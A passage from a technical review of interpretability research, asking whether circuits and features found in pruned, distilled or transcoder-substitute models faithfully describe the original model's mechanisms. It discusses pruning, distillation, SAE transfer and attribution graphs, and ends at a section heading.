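The most careful comparison of circuits is Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026). Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from two vision transformers, DeiT-III and DeiT-B, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang then fine-tuned the pruned models and an unpruned control for two epochs (passes through the training images).

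For each of 100 image classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang searched DeiT-III for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to the class. As in Gao and colleagues' method, each of the model's 74,160 nodes had a learned on-off switch. Such searches can produce misleading circuits, so Zhang took three precautions.

The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, because circuits trained on the correct labels can follow rules that the model doesn't use. In one check, circuits trained on labels learned to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class with 92.9% accuracy.

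Zhang also limited the amplification that Drori had identified, in which LayerNorm enlarges the few remaining nodes after ablation. Drori had reused the full model's scales, but when Zhang tried this during training, nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang's solution, the LayerNorm clamp, divides by whichever scale is larger:

scale = max(scale in the full model, scale after ablation)

If the full model divides by a scale of 10 and ablation lowers the scale to 4, the clamped model still divides by 10, so the surviving nodes' activations are not scaled up. If ablation raises the scale to 13, the clamped model divides by 13.

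Finally, Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity, because a circuit can be smaller simply by reproducing its model less well. The measure was Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

A circuit that agrees with its model on 90% of images has a κ of 0.8 if chance agreement is 50%, but only 0.5 if chance agreement is 80%. For each class, Zhang trimmed the models' circuits to match the one with the lowest κ. The original model's alligator circuit started with a κ of 0.72 and 16.7% of the nodes. The lowest κ for that class was 0.68, so Zhang trimmed it to 15.8% of the nodes.

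These choices affect the result. When Zhang removed the clamp, the pruned models' circuits looked slightly smaller than the original's instead of larger, although most of these differences were within the noise. The order of the training images also mattered. On 20 classes, one 90%-pruned model's circuits were 6.1 percentage points larger than the original's when all the images of the class came first, but only 1.5 points larger when Zhang shuffled them.

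### Fewer weights, but no fewer nodes

The table shows results for DeiT-III after Wanda pruning and fine-tuning on labels. The modularity gap measures how cleanly the weights divide into groups with few connections between them, compared with shuffled weights.

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Average circuit, share of nodes | Average circuit, share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
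| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Pruning made the weights more modular, but the circuits grew slightly. In the four models pruned with Wanda, including two that recovered through distillation, circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the original, an increase of roughly 400 to 600 nodes from about 11,000. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many of their nodes as before pruning.

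Fine-tuning explains part of the growth. In a separate comparison, the control's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and the 70%-pruned model's were another 0.58 points larger. Zhang's method of measuring circuits may explain some of the rest. After mean ablation of a random 10% of nodes, the original kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models about half, and the 90%-pruned models almost none. More nodes may have to stay on in such fragile models even if the mechanism is the same. When Zhang replaced nodes' activity with values from other images instead of averages, the distilled 70%-pruned model still had larger circuits, but the distilled 90%-pruned model no longer clearly did.

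The pruned models' circuits did not take up a smaller share of the remaining weights than the original's circuit did. Counting weights would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights as the original's at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. They had fewer weights because the whole model did. A 70%-pruned model has only 30% of its weights left, so a circuit with 24.2% of those contains 0.242 × 0.3, or about 7%, of the original model's weights, compared with 22.8% for the original's circuit.

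A smaller weight count is therefore not evidence of a simpler mechanism. Suppose a neuron in the circuit adds up 1,000 inputs before pruning and 300 afterwards. A researcher still has to work out what that neuron represents and how later parts of the model use it, and the number of neurons to explain hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues also measured circuit size in edges, so some of the 16-fold reduction they reported for weight-sparse models may reflect fewer inputs per neuron.

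Zhang's control, which was fine-tuned but not pruned, matters even more for other measures of interpretability. Discriminability, for example, measures how well a neuron's activity separates one class from the rest, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. Among the neurons most important to each class, fine-tuning alone lowered average discriminability from 0.853 in the original to 0.773 in the control. The fine-tuned 70%-pruned model averaged 0.791, so pruning, if anything, offset some of the loss. Across measures of neurons, SAE features and attribution maps (which show the pixels that drive a prediction), fine-tuning alone had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons.

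### The restoration test

Equal circuit sizes don't show that the circuits are the same. Zhang could not easily compare them node by node, because two searches had an overlap of only 0.65 (the nodes in both circuits divided by the nodes in either). The restoration test offers a causal link between the original's circuits and the pruned model:

1. Find a class's circuit in the original.
2. Prune the original to 70% in one step, with no recovery training, and measure how far the average log-probability of the correct class falls on images of that class.
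3. Put back some of the removed weights that connect nodes in the circuit, leaving the rest of the model pruned.
4. Measure how much of the fall this reverses.
5. Repeat with equally many weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes.

Restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage from Wanda pruning and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. The restored weights made up only about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers. Pruning reduced accuracy on alligators, the class with the largest fall in log-probability, from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

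As controls, Zhang restored weights from other classes' circuits, from random sets of nodes, and from outside the circuit but in the same layers and with similar pruning scores. None of these undid more than 42% of the damage. In a stricter comparison with exactly equal numbers of weights, restoring the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage from Wanda pruning, while restoring the control weights undid 8%. The benefit therefore depended on where the weights were, not just on how many were restored or how highly the pruning method scored them. In DeiT-B, restoring the class's own circuit undid 80% of the damage.

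This result is good evidence that the original's circuits still matter in the pruned model. The restored weights worked even though everything around them was still pruned, so the surviving parts must have been exchanging signals in a compatible form. A finding about where the original makes a decision also correctly predicted where the pruned model needed repair.

The restoration test doesn't support inferring how the original works from a pruned variant. Zhang took the circuits for this test only from the original, so the test can't show that a circuit found in a pruned model would matter in the original. Restoring weights also makes the pruned model more like the original, so the test shows where pruning did its damage but not how the pruned model produces its outputs without those weights. And the models had no recovery training, which might have created new mechanisms that compensate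 for the damage.

Pruning individual weights keeps every node, so the reverse test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a class's circuit from a pruned model after recovery training and test the same nodes in the original, as with GPT-2's nine copying heads. They could use a circuit from the fine-tuned control for comparison.

The overlap between the pruned model's circuit and the original's would also be informative, despite the noise. The overlap expected from repeated searches is 0.65, far above the roughly 0.08 expected by chance for two circuits with 15% of the nodes each.

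### Surviving parts can change what they do

Pruning can leave a circuit's components intact but reverse their effect. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned whole heads or whole MLP neurons from GPT-2 small and, without recovery training, tested it on indirect object identification (IOI). Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in the known IOI circuit intact, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Random guessing between the two names would score 50%, so the pruned model systematically chose the wrong name.

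The name mover heads had started attending to the wrong name. One of them gave "John" 65% of its attention and "Mary" 5%. The heads were apparently still copying whichever name they attended to, so they now raised the logit for "John". A researcher who studied only the pruned model could correctly learn that these heads copy names, but would be wrong about which name they promote in GPT-2.

It is unclear why the heads changed targets. The route from the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer name movers away from "John", was weaker in all 12 pruned models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the change to the loss of the largest neurons, but the method they describe removes the smallest.

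Perplexity, the usual measure of general performance, would not have revealed the problem. This model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 75, while a model that had lost 30% of its heads at random had a worse perplexity, 140, but did better on IOI. Both figures are far higher than the original's 11.5, so nobody would accept either model as a faithful variant. Recovery training might restore the outputs, but it could do so by repairing the original circuit or by building a new one.

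Milder pruning seems to preserve which components matter. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights from the image-processing parts of two models that answer questions about pictures. About 21 of the 25 most important components were the same before and after pruning. But one of the models, LLaVA, has only around 50 such components, so two random lists of 25 would share about 13. They also trained crosscoders and classed more than 90% of features as shared, but many of those features pointed in quite different directions in the original and pruned models. They used only 672 images for training and testing, so some of that difference could be noise.

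### Do SAE features carry over?

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested whether SAEs trained on the original GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B still describe the pruned models, as others did with base and chat models. Despite the paper's general title, the only compression method they tested was Wanda at 50% sparsity.

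In the residual stream of Gemma's layer 12, an SAE trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variation in the pruned model's activity, and one trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The original's SAE raised the prediction loss from 3.125 to 3.234, less than the new one, which raised it to 3.297. For attention outputs, the original's SAE explained 80% of the variation and the new one 86%. The MLP figures are hard to trust because the loss without any SAE should be the same in every column, but it is listed as 5.06 in the original SAE's column and 3.13 in the others.

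Gupte and colleagues also used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether editing features can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. In the residual stream, the new SAE did better on all three facts about cities, and the original's SAE did better on all three about Nobel laureates. So the original's features were about as useful in the pruned model as features learned from that model.

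They then proposed pruning the SAE itself instead of training a new one. The original model's SAE still explained 86.7% of the variation in the residual stream with 25% of its weights removed, and 82.8% with 50% removed. In GPT-2, reconstruction stayed good until they had removed about 85% to 90% of the SAE's weights. Pruning the SAE could save storage, but it isn't needed for transfer, since the unpruned SAE worked about as well.

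If an SAE reconstructs a pruned model's activations well, that is only weak evidence that the model still works in the same way. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to a version of the model with half its weights removed by the Wanda pruning method. The share of variation in the activations that the SAE missed rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the pruned model could barely predict text. Its perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, which is about as uncertain as choosing at random among 34,000 tokens.

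Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and matched their features. With Wanda at 30% sparsity, 67% to 79% of features matched in the two Gemma models. But when two SAEs were trained on the same model with different seeds, fewer than 4% of features matched. A pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so the high match rates probably arose because the SAEs shared a seed. A shared seed could also help explain their most surprising result, that rarely active features survive pruning best. These features receive few updates in training, so they may match because they stay close to the same starting point.

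*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes a method that avoids the seed problem by applying one fixed SAE to both the original and compressed models and correlating each feature's activity between them.

These SAE tests all measure whether the original's features describe the pruned model. Testing an interpretability-tuned variant would require the reverse, training an SAE on the variant and applying it to the original. When researchers tried both directions with Mistral's base and chat models, the SAE trained on the altered model (chat) transferred less well.

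### Removing weights or reorganising the computation

Training with sparse weights gives small circuits when pruning does not. Zhang hypothesises that this is because training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Neither magnitude pruning nor Wanda uses information about which class a weight serves, so neither encourages separate circuits for different classes.

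If this is right, there may be a trade-off between legibility and transfer. A pruned model would keep more of the original's mechanisms but be no easier to interpret. Training a model to be sparse would make it easier to interpret by reorganising its computation, but that would also make its circuits less likely to match the original's. Sparse-attention training fits this pattern. Draye and colleagues used it to make GPT-2's circuits much smaller, but the resulting model kept at most about half of the original's most important heads.

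The hypothesis is still largely untested. Zhang counted nodes in image classifiers, while Gao and colleagues counted edges in language models, so the contrast between their results may have other causes. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. That would show whether sparse training makes the circuits smaller, but testing the trade-off would also require checking those circuits in the dense model. Even a method that only removes weights may not preserve mechanisms, as GPT-2's reversed name movers show.

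The trade-off may also be avoidable. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes rewriting a dense model's existing weight matrices in terms of new units with few inputs and outputs. At matched fidelity, this gave a better balance between circuit size and quality than learned sparse replacements did. The method changes the units used to describe the computation, so it may not need to reorganise the computation itself.

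*Circuit Condensation* (2026) provides direct evidence because it combines cutting with training to make circuits easier to analyse. The method repeatedly cuts the least important edges for one behaviour and trains a small adapter to reproduce the original's outputs through the remaining edges. It reverses any cut that harms the behaviour or general language modelling on held-out data. The resulting circuits were better predictors of the original's failures than circuits of the same size found without training.

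But an adapter trained to imitate the original's outputs may learn to imitate its mistakes too, even if it computes them differently. To test whether the original uses the same mechanism, one could ablate the same edges in the original, without the adapter, and check whether the behaviour disappears.

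## Does a distilled model work the way its teacher does?

Distillation trains a whole model to imitate another's outputs, but the student may compute those outputs differently. The best-studied student, a version of GPT-2 with half the layers, kept recognisable parts of some circuits but lost the one for indirect object identification (IOI). It probably inherited the surviving parts with GPT-2's weights rather than learning them from GPT-2's outputs. This evidence is indirect because developers distil models mainly to make them smaller or better at reasoning, not to make them easier to interpret.

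### Learning from outputs

A teacher's probabilities contain more information than the right answer alone, because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. The usual loss, as described by Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, combines both:

loss = α × CE(right answer, student) + (1 − α) × τ² × CE(teacher, student)

CE is the cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities, and α sets how much the right answers count. In the second term, both models divide their logits by a temperature, τ, before converting them to probabilities. If the logits of two tokens differ by 4, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while a temperature of 4 gives 73% and 27%. The student learns more from the less likely answers when the temperature is higher.

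This loss does not depend on the student's internal activity, and training covers only a limited set of inputs. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) points out that several functions can fit the teacher's outputs on those inputs and still differ elsewhere. Training the student to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input rules out some of these functions, but it still constrains only outputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) reports that distillation methods differ greatly in how well students cope with misleading cues in their training data.

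A student may not learn what its teacher's outputs don't reveal. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes models that were trained to forget Korean or some kinds of arithmetic but relearned them quickly when fine-tuned again. Students that started from random weights and imitated these models also behaved as if they had forgotten, but they relearned much more slowly. The teachers had apparently kept hidden traces of these abilities, which the students never acquired. An auditor who examined only such a student could wrongly conclude that the teacher had also lost the ability.

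### The student's starting weights

Students often fail to match even their teacher's outputs. Stanton and colleagues showed this in 2021 with image classifiers, using the same architecture for student and teacher so that a perfect copy was possible. A small network for recognising digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, but a larger network that sorted images into 100 classes agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80%, even with extra training images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best agreement was 86%, and students trained on a different teacher often agreed with that group nearly as well.

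The student's starting weights made a large difference. Stanton and colleagues started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the students settled on a different solution and often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help.

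A variant that starts from the original's trained weights is therefore much more likely to reach the same solution than one that starts from random weights, even if the latter is trained on the original's outputs.

More recent studies also found imperfect agreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students trained on small datasets gained more from distillation when they matched the teacher more closely, but none matched it completely. For *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, including control students whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability. Students of a real teacher were often only slightly more similar to the teacher than the controls were. Where the effect was larger, agreement tended to rise most on inputs that the teacher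 got wrong. Mistakes that a distilled model shares with its teacher are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the student may simply have learned to reproduce them.

### What GPT-2's student kept

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the internals of three teachers with those of their students: GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, BERT with DistilBERT, and Llama-3.1-8B with Minitron-4B. Each student has half its teacher's layers. The tasks were IOI, answering factual questions, and continuing a sequence of numbers written as digits or words, though not every pair was tested on every task.

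They examined GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 most closely on number sequences embedded in text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They mean-ablated heads and MLPs, and kept those whose removal cut the logit difference by at least 20%. The resulting circuits preserved about 80% of each model's logit difference. The table labels each head as layer.head and shows the share of the logit difference lost when they ablated it.

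| Role | GPT-2 head | Loss | DistilGPT-2 head | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | 1.5 | 28% | None found | |
| Detects the numbers | 4.4 | 33% | 2.4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last position | 7.11 | 42% | 3.11 | 73% |
| Works out the next number | 9.1 | 35% | 4.1 | 78% |

The student had also merged some parts. Its fifth MLP resembled two neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 that help compute the next number. Another GPT-2 MLP, which slightly favoured repeating the last number, had no clear counterpart in the student.

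Even a well-matched head functioned somewhat differently in the two models. When Haskins and Adams translated the output of the last head in the table into tokens, the next number was among the top five in 87% of examples for GPT-2 and 97% for DistilGPT-2. But the previous number was also among the top five in 59% of examples for GPT-2, compared with 4% for DistilGPT-2.

Each matched head has the same index within its layer in both models. With 12 heads per layer, three such matches would occur by chance about once in 1,700 times. The likely explanation is that DistilGPT-2 started with a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, including these heads. The results are therefore good evidence that inherited heads can survive distillation, but little evidence that imitating a teacher's outputs recreates its mechanisms. Training the same copied layers on ordinary text, without a teacher, would help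 separate the effect of copying from the effect of imitation.

Each component also mattered more in the student than in the teacher. On average, ablating one head or MLP reduced performance by 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. The loss rose from 6.3% to 16.9% in the BERT pair and from 0.8% to 2.2% in the Llama pair. Halving the number of layers could alone double the average loss, but these increases were 2.6-fold to fourfold, so the students probably also lacked components that could compensate for the ablated one. Measuring a head's importance in the student would therefore overestimate its importance in the teacher.

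### One circuit survives and another does not

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested the same GPT-2 pair on "greater than" and IOI. DistilGPT-2 got 87% of the "greater than" prompts right, compared with GPT-2's 94%. Head 4.1 in the student attended to the earlier year much as head 9.1 does in GPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams matched the same two heads on number sequences. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively moving the mechanism to an earlier layer, but a simpler explanation is that the student inherited the head from GPT-2.

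On IOI, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, so the student usually preferred the wrong name. Haskins and Adams had found a loose match for one of GPT-2's name mover heads, but it attended less to the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka checked the student's closest candidates and found that none attended selectively to the right name, although some had attention patterns that correlated fairly well with GPT-2's. They suggest that the student may simply favour names that appear more often, but they did not test this.

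DistilGPT-2's failure on the IOI task is obvious from its outputs, so researchers are unlikely to use it to explain how GPT-2 does the task. A student that solved the task by a different method from its teacher would be a greater risk for transfer, because the difference might not show in its outputs.

Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score that might detect such cases. They match each part of the teacher to the student part with the most similar activity, then compare the two parts' influence:

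influence = loss from ablating the part / largest such loss in the same model

alignment = average of similarity × (1 − |teacher's influence − student's influence|)

If two parts have a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.5, they contribute 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Two equally similar parts with no influence in either model contribute the full 0.9. Most parts matter little to any one task, so these unimportant parts can keep the average high even when the important parts differ.

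That seems to have happened with IOI, where the GPT-2 pair scored 0.92 despite the student's failure. The score for number sequences was 0.95, and GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 even though DistilBERT is not GPT-2's student. Other ways of matching parts and scaling their influence changed the scores but not the order of the three teacher–student pairs. The measure may help rank students, but a high score doesn't show that a student uses its teacher's circuit.

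### Distilled reasoning models

Some students don't start from their teacher's weights. For example, DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training existing Qwen models on solutions written by its much larger model, R1. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three of these students and the Qwen models they started from.

Most features were shared, but some appeared specific to the students, including features for noticing a possible mistake and for checking an answer. When the researchers ablated features that were more specific to the student and active at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", the student became much less likely to produce those words, but the starting model was hardly affected. Strengthening one feature made the student check its answer repeatedly, even for "What is 5-1?"

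The crosscoders used the L1 penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model, although the ablations are some evidence that the differences between the models were real. The larger problem for transfer is that the comparison doesn't include R1, so it shows what distillation changed in the student but not whether the teacher reasons with similar features.

In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) note that studies of distilled models' internals commonly compare each model with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher. They compared students of different teachers, some of which wrote long, reflective solutions and some short ones. Students of the reflective teachers shared a small set of directions in their weight updates. Removing these directions cut words such as "wait" to at most 10% of their former frequency, though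 removing equally strong random directions often did nearly as much. This helps locate the imitated style in the student but doesn't show how the teacher produces it.

### Training a student to match a circuit

If training on outputs doesn't determine which mechanism a student learns, researchers can also train the student to match its teacher's mechanism. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this in *Circuit Distillation*, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion parameters. One task was tracking objects in boxes, which Prakash and colleagues had used to study fine-tuning. The other was a theory-of-mind task, in which the model had to infer what a character believes when that character may not have seen what happened.

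The method has three steps:

1. Find the heads that matter for the task in each model.
2. Ablate each head, and pair every student head with the teacher head whose removal leaves the teacher closest to the same accuracy.
3. Train only the student's circuit heads, using the teacher's answers and a term that rewards similar activity in paired heads.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity. For a batch of prompts, it compares which prompts produce similar activity in the student's head with which do so in the teacher's. It is 1 if the two patterns are identical, even if one head's activity is a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other's. The full loss is:

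loss = task loss + 0.5 × Σ(1 − CKA), summed over the paired heads

The table shows accuracy with the whole model running. Output distillation trained all the student's weights to match the teacher's probabilities. The layer-matching control applied CKA to whole attention layers instead of paired heads.

| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
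| None | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Output distillation | 76% | 78% | 61% | 63% |
| Layer matching | 74% | 79% | 59% | 63% |
| Circuit distillation | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| Randomly paired heads | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |

The teachers scored 85% on the boxes task and 76% on theory of mind. Circuit distillation beat output distillation by only one to four percentage points, but it updated just 11% to 15% of the student's heads. Pairing heads at random made the students worse than they were before training, so the choice of heads mattered.

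### Does matched activity prove a matched mechanism?

A distilled model doesn't work the way its teacher does. In the BERT pair, Haskins and Adams found MLPs with a similarity of 0.93, but ablating them reduced the teacher's performance by 77% and the student's by only 5%. CKA ignores rotations, which can change how later layers use a head's output. Pairing heads by importance is also crude, since two heads with different functions can be equally important.

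Wadhwa and colleagues therefore tested the smaller student's mechanism more directly, using new box-tracking prompts. Average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but only to 0.41 after training on answers alone. Because the loss included CKA, this mostly confirms that the training achieved its objective. Two other measures are more informative because the loss did not include them.

The first was attention to the object in the right box, which certain teacher heads use to fetch the answer. Three corresponding student heads gave that object 37% of their attention before training, 44% after training on answers and 56% after circuit distillation. The second was path patching, which measured how much each head directly affected the answer. The rank correlation between the effects of paired heads was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 after circuit distillation.

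The student's mechanism had thus moved closer to the teacher's, but with a correlation of 0.55, the two still differed considerably. The path patching covered only the heads that act directly on the output, not the earlier ones that determine where those heads attend. Patching the teacher's activity into the student through a learned map would be a stronger test.

Circuit distillation also requires researchers to already know the teacher's circuit. It could help them build a legible student with a known mechanism, but not discover an unknown one. The bridges that Gao and colleagues trained between sparse and dense models avoid this requirement by matching activity throughout the network.

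### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Another approach is to predict one model's circuit from another's, then test the prediction. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, did this with models of different sizes from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They paired models by family, not by whether one was distilled from the other.

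They score the importance of every head and MLP in the smaller model, giving a list s. A learned matrix W converts it into scores for the larger model, and a sigmoid turns each score into a number m between 0 and 1:

m = sigmoid(sW)

The larger model then reads a corrupted prompt, while each part receives a mixture of its activity on the clean and corrupted prompts:

activity = m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted

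Training adjusts W to minimise:

KL(clean output, output with mixed activity) + λ × average m

The first term rewards restoring the larger model's normal output, and the second rewards doing so with few parts. Training W requires running the larger model many times, but it doesn't require finding that model's circuit first.

The six tasks were IOI, multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction, and easy and hard science questions. To test a prediction, Shao and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked parts of the larger model, measured how much of the model's behaviour those parts recovered, and averaged the results over circuits of different sizes. An untrained W scored about 0.25. In the hardest test, they trained W on five tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth.

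Predictions from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 3-billion-parameter one averaged 0.44 in this test, compared with 0.38 for searching the larger model directly. But the direct search was barely better than chance on three of the six tasks, so beating it was not difficult.

Where direct search worked well, the predictions scored much lower. On multiple-choice questions, direct search scored 1.02 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the best prediction from the smallest Llama scored 0.51. In Qwen, direct search scored between 1.07 and 1.13, and the best predictions scored between 0.30 and 0.37. The researchers report that the method recovered 28% of the direct score for the smallest Qwen pair, but that falls to about 6% after subtracting what an untrained W achieves. For IOI in GPT-2 medium, direct search scored 1.42, while a prediction from GPT-2 small, trained on the other tasks,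 scored 0.25, no better than chance.

Some information transferred between the Llama models. Shuffling the small model's importance scores cut the multiple-choice result from 0.48 to 0.27, so the prediction depended on which parts mattered in the small model. But the method predicts only which parts are important, not what they do.

Researchers could train the same kind of map between an interpretability-tuned variant and its original. If the two models shared an architecture and starting weights, researchers could first try the simplest map, pairing each part with its counterpart, and use W only if that failed. Either way, they would test the predicted circuit in the original, where a poor match would show up as low recovery.

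## Can the original be made readable without retraining it?

Researchers can also leave the original's weights alone and rewrite its computation in more readable units. This reduces the transfer problem but doesn't remove it, because exact rewritings tend to have too many connections to read, and the readable ones are approximations that may work differently from the original. Findings about the original's own neurons don't need to transfer, and research from 2026 suggests that studying those neurons is more practical than much of the field had assumed.

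The evidence on transcoders is mostly direct, because researchers tested findings from a readable substitute inside the original model. Most of the evidence on Sparse Weight Decomposition, a newer method, concerns only the substitute.

### Swapping layers for transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built readable substitutes for all of a model's MLPs. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

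- features at layer l: aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)
- approximate MLP output at layer l: ŷₗ = Σ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ, summed over layers k up to l

Here xₗ is the residual stream, E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the original MLP's output, with a penalty that keeps few features active.

The researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

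When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the resulting replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees this often is a poor guide to the original.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a separate, corrected version for each prompt they studied:

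1. Run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization scales and the output of each MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and hold the attention patterns and scales at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed.
4. Draw a graph of how the active features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms affect one another and the output.

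If an MLP contributes 5 units in some direction and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error term adds the missing 0.8. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models share a mechanism. The error terms also stay constant when a researcher changes an earlier feature, although the corresponding part of the original's MLP output might change.

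### Testing the graph in the original

A graph of the local replacement model is a hypothesis about the original model. It is easier to test than a circuit from a separately trained sparse model, because transcoder features already correspond to directions in the original's activity. Researchers can change those directions without first training a bridge between models.

One test used the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku. The graph showed one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the graph predicted which part of the answer would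 change but not exactly how.

More systematic tests gave similar results. The researchers ablated features in the original and measured the effects on later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

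Larger transcoders did not help with this, and may have been slightly worse, even though they reconstructed the original's activity more accurately. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't ensure a closer match in mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their tests of individual graphs as very coarse. They usually changed several related features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and kept the range with the largest effect. They also held attention patterns fixed. The results are better evidence for the broad steps in a graph than for its individual edges.

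### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the original's MLPs, and the difference might appear only on unfamiliar text. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by matching the output of every MLP, not just the model's final answer, but they say neither measure guarantees the same mechanism.

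The cross-layer design can also hide steps that the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, showed seven Copenhagen features activating one another in sequence. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to follow. But in the ordinary graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph didn't show this interaction. If it also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

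Both kinds of graph also take the original's attention patterns as given. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". For the same reason, the graphs would miss a central step in indirect object identification (IOI), where S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to these graphs.

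Error terms can also make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A safety audit would often involve text of this kind. Unlike a separate variant, though, the graph at least shows how much of the original's computation it leaves unexplained.

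Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research.

### Splitting each matrix into two sparse ones

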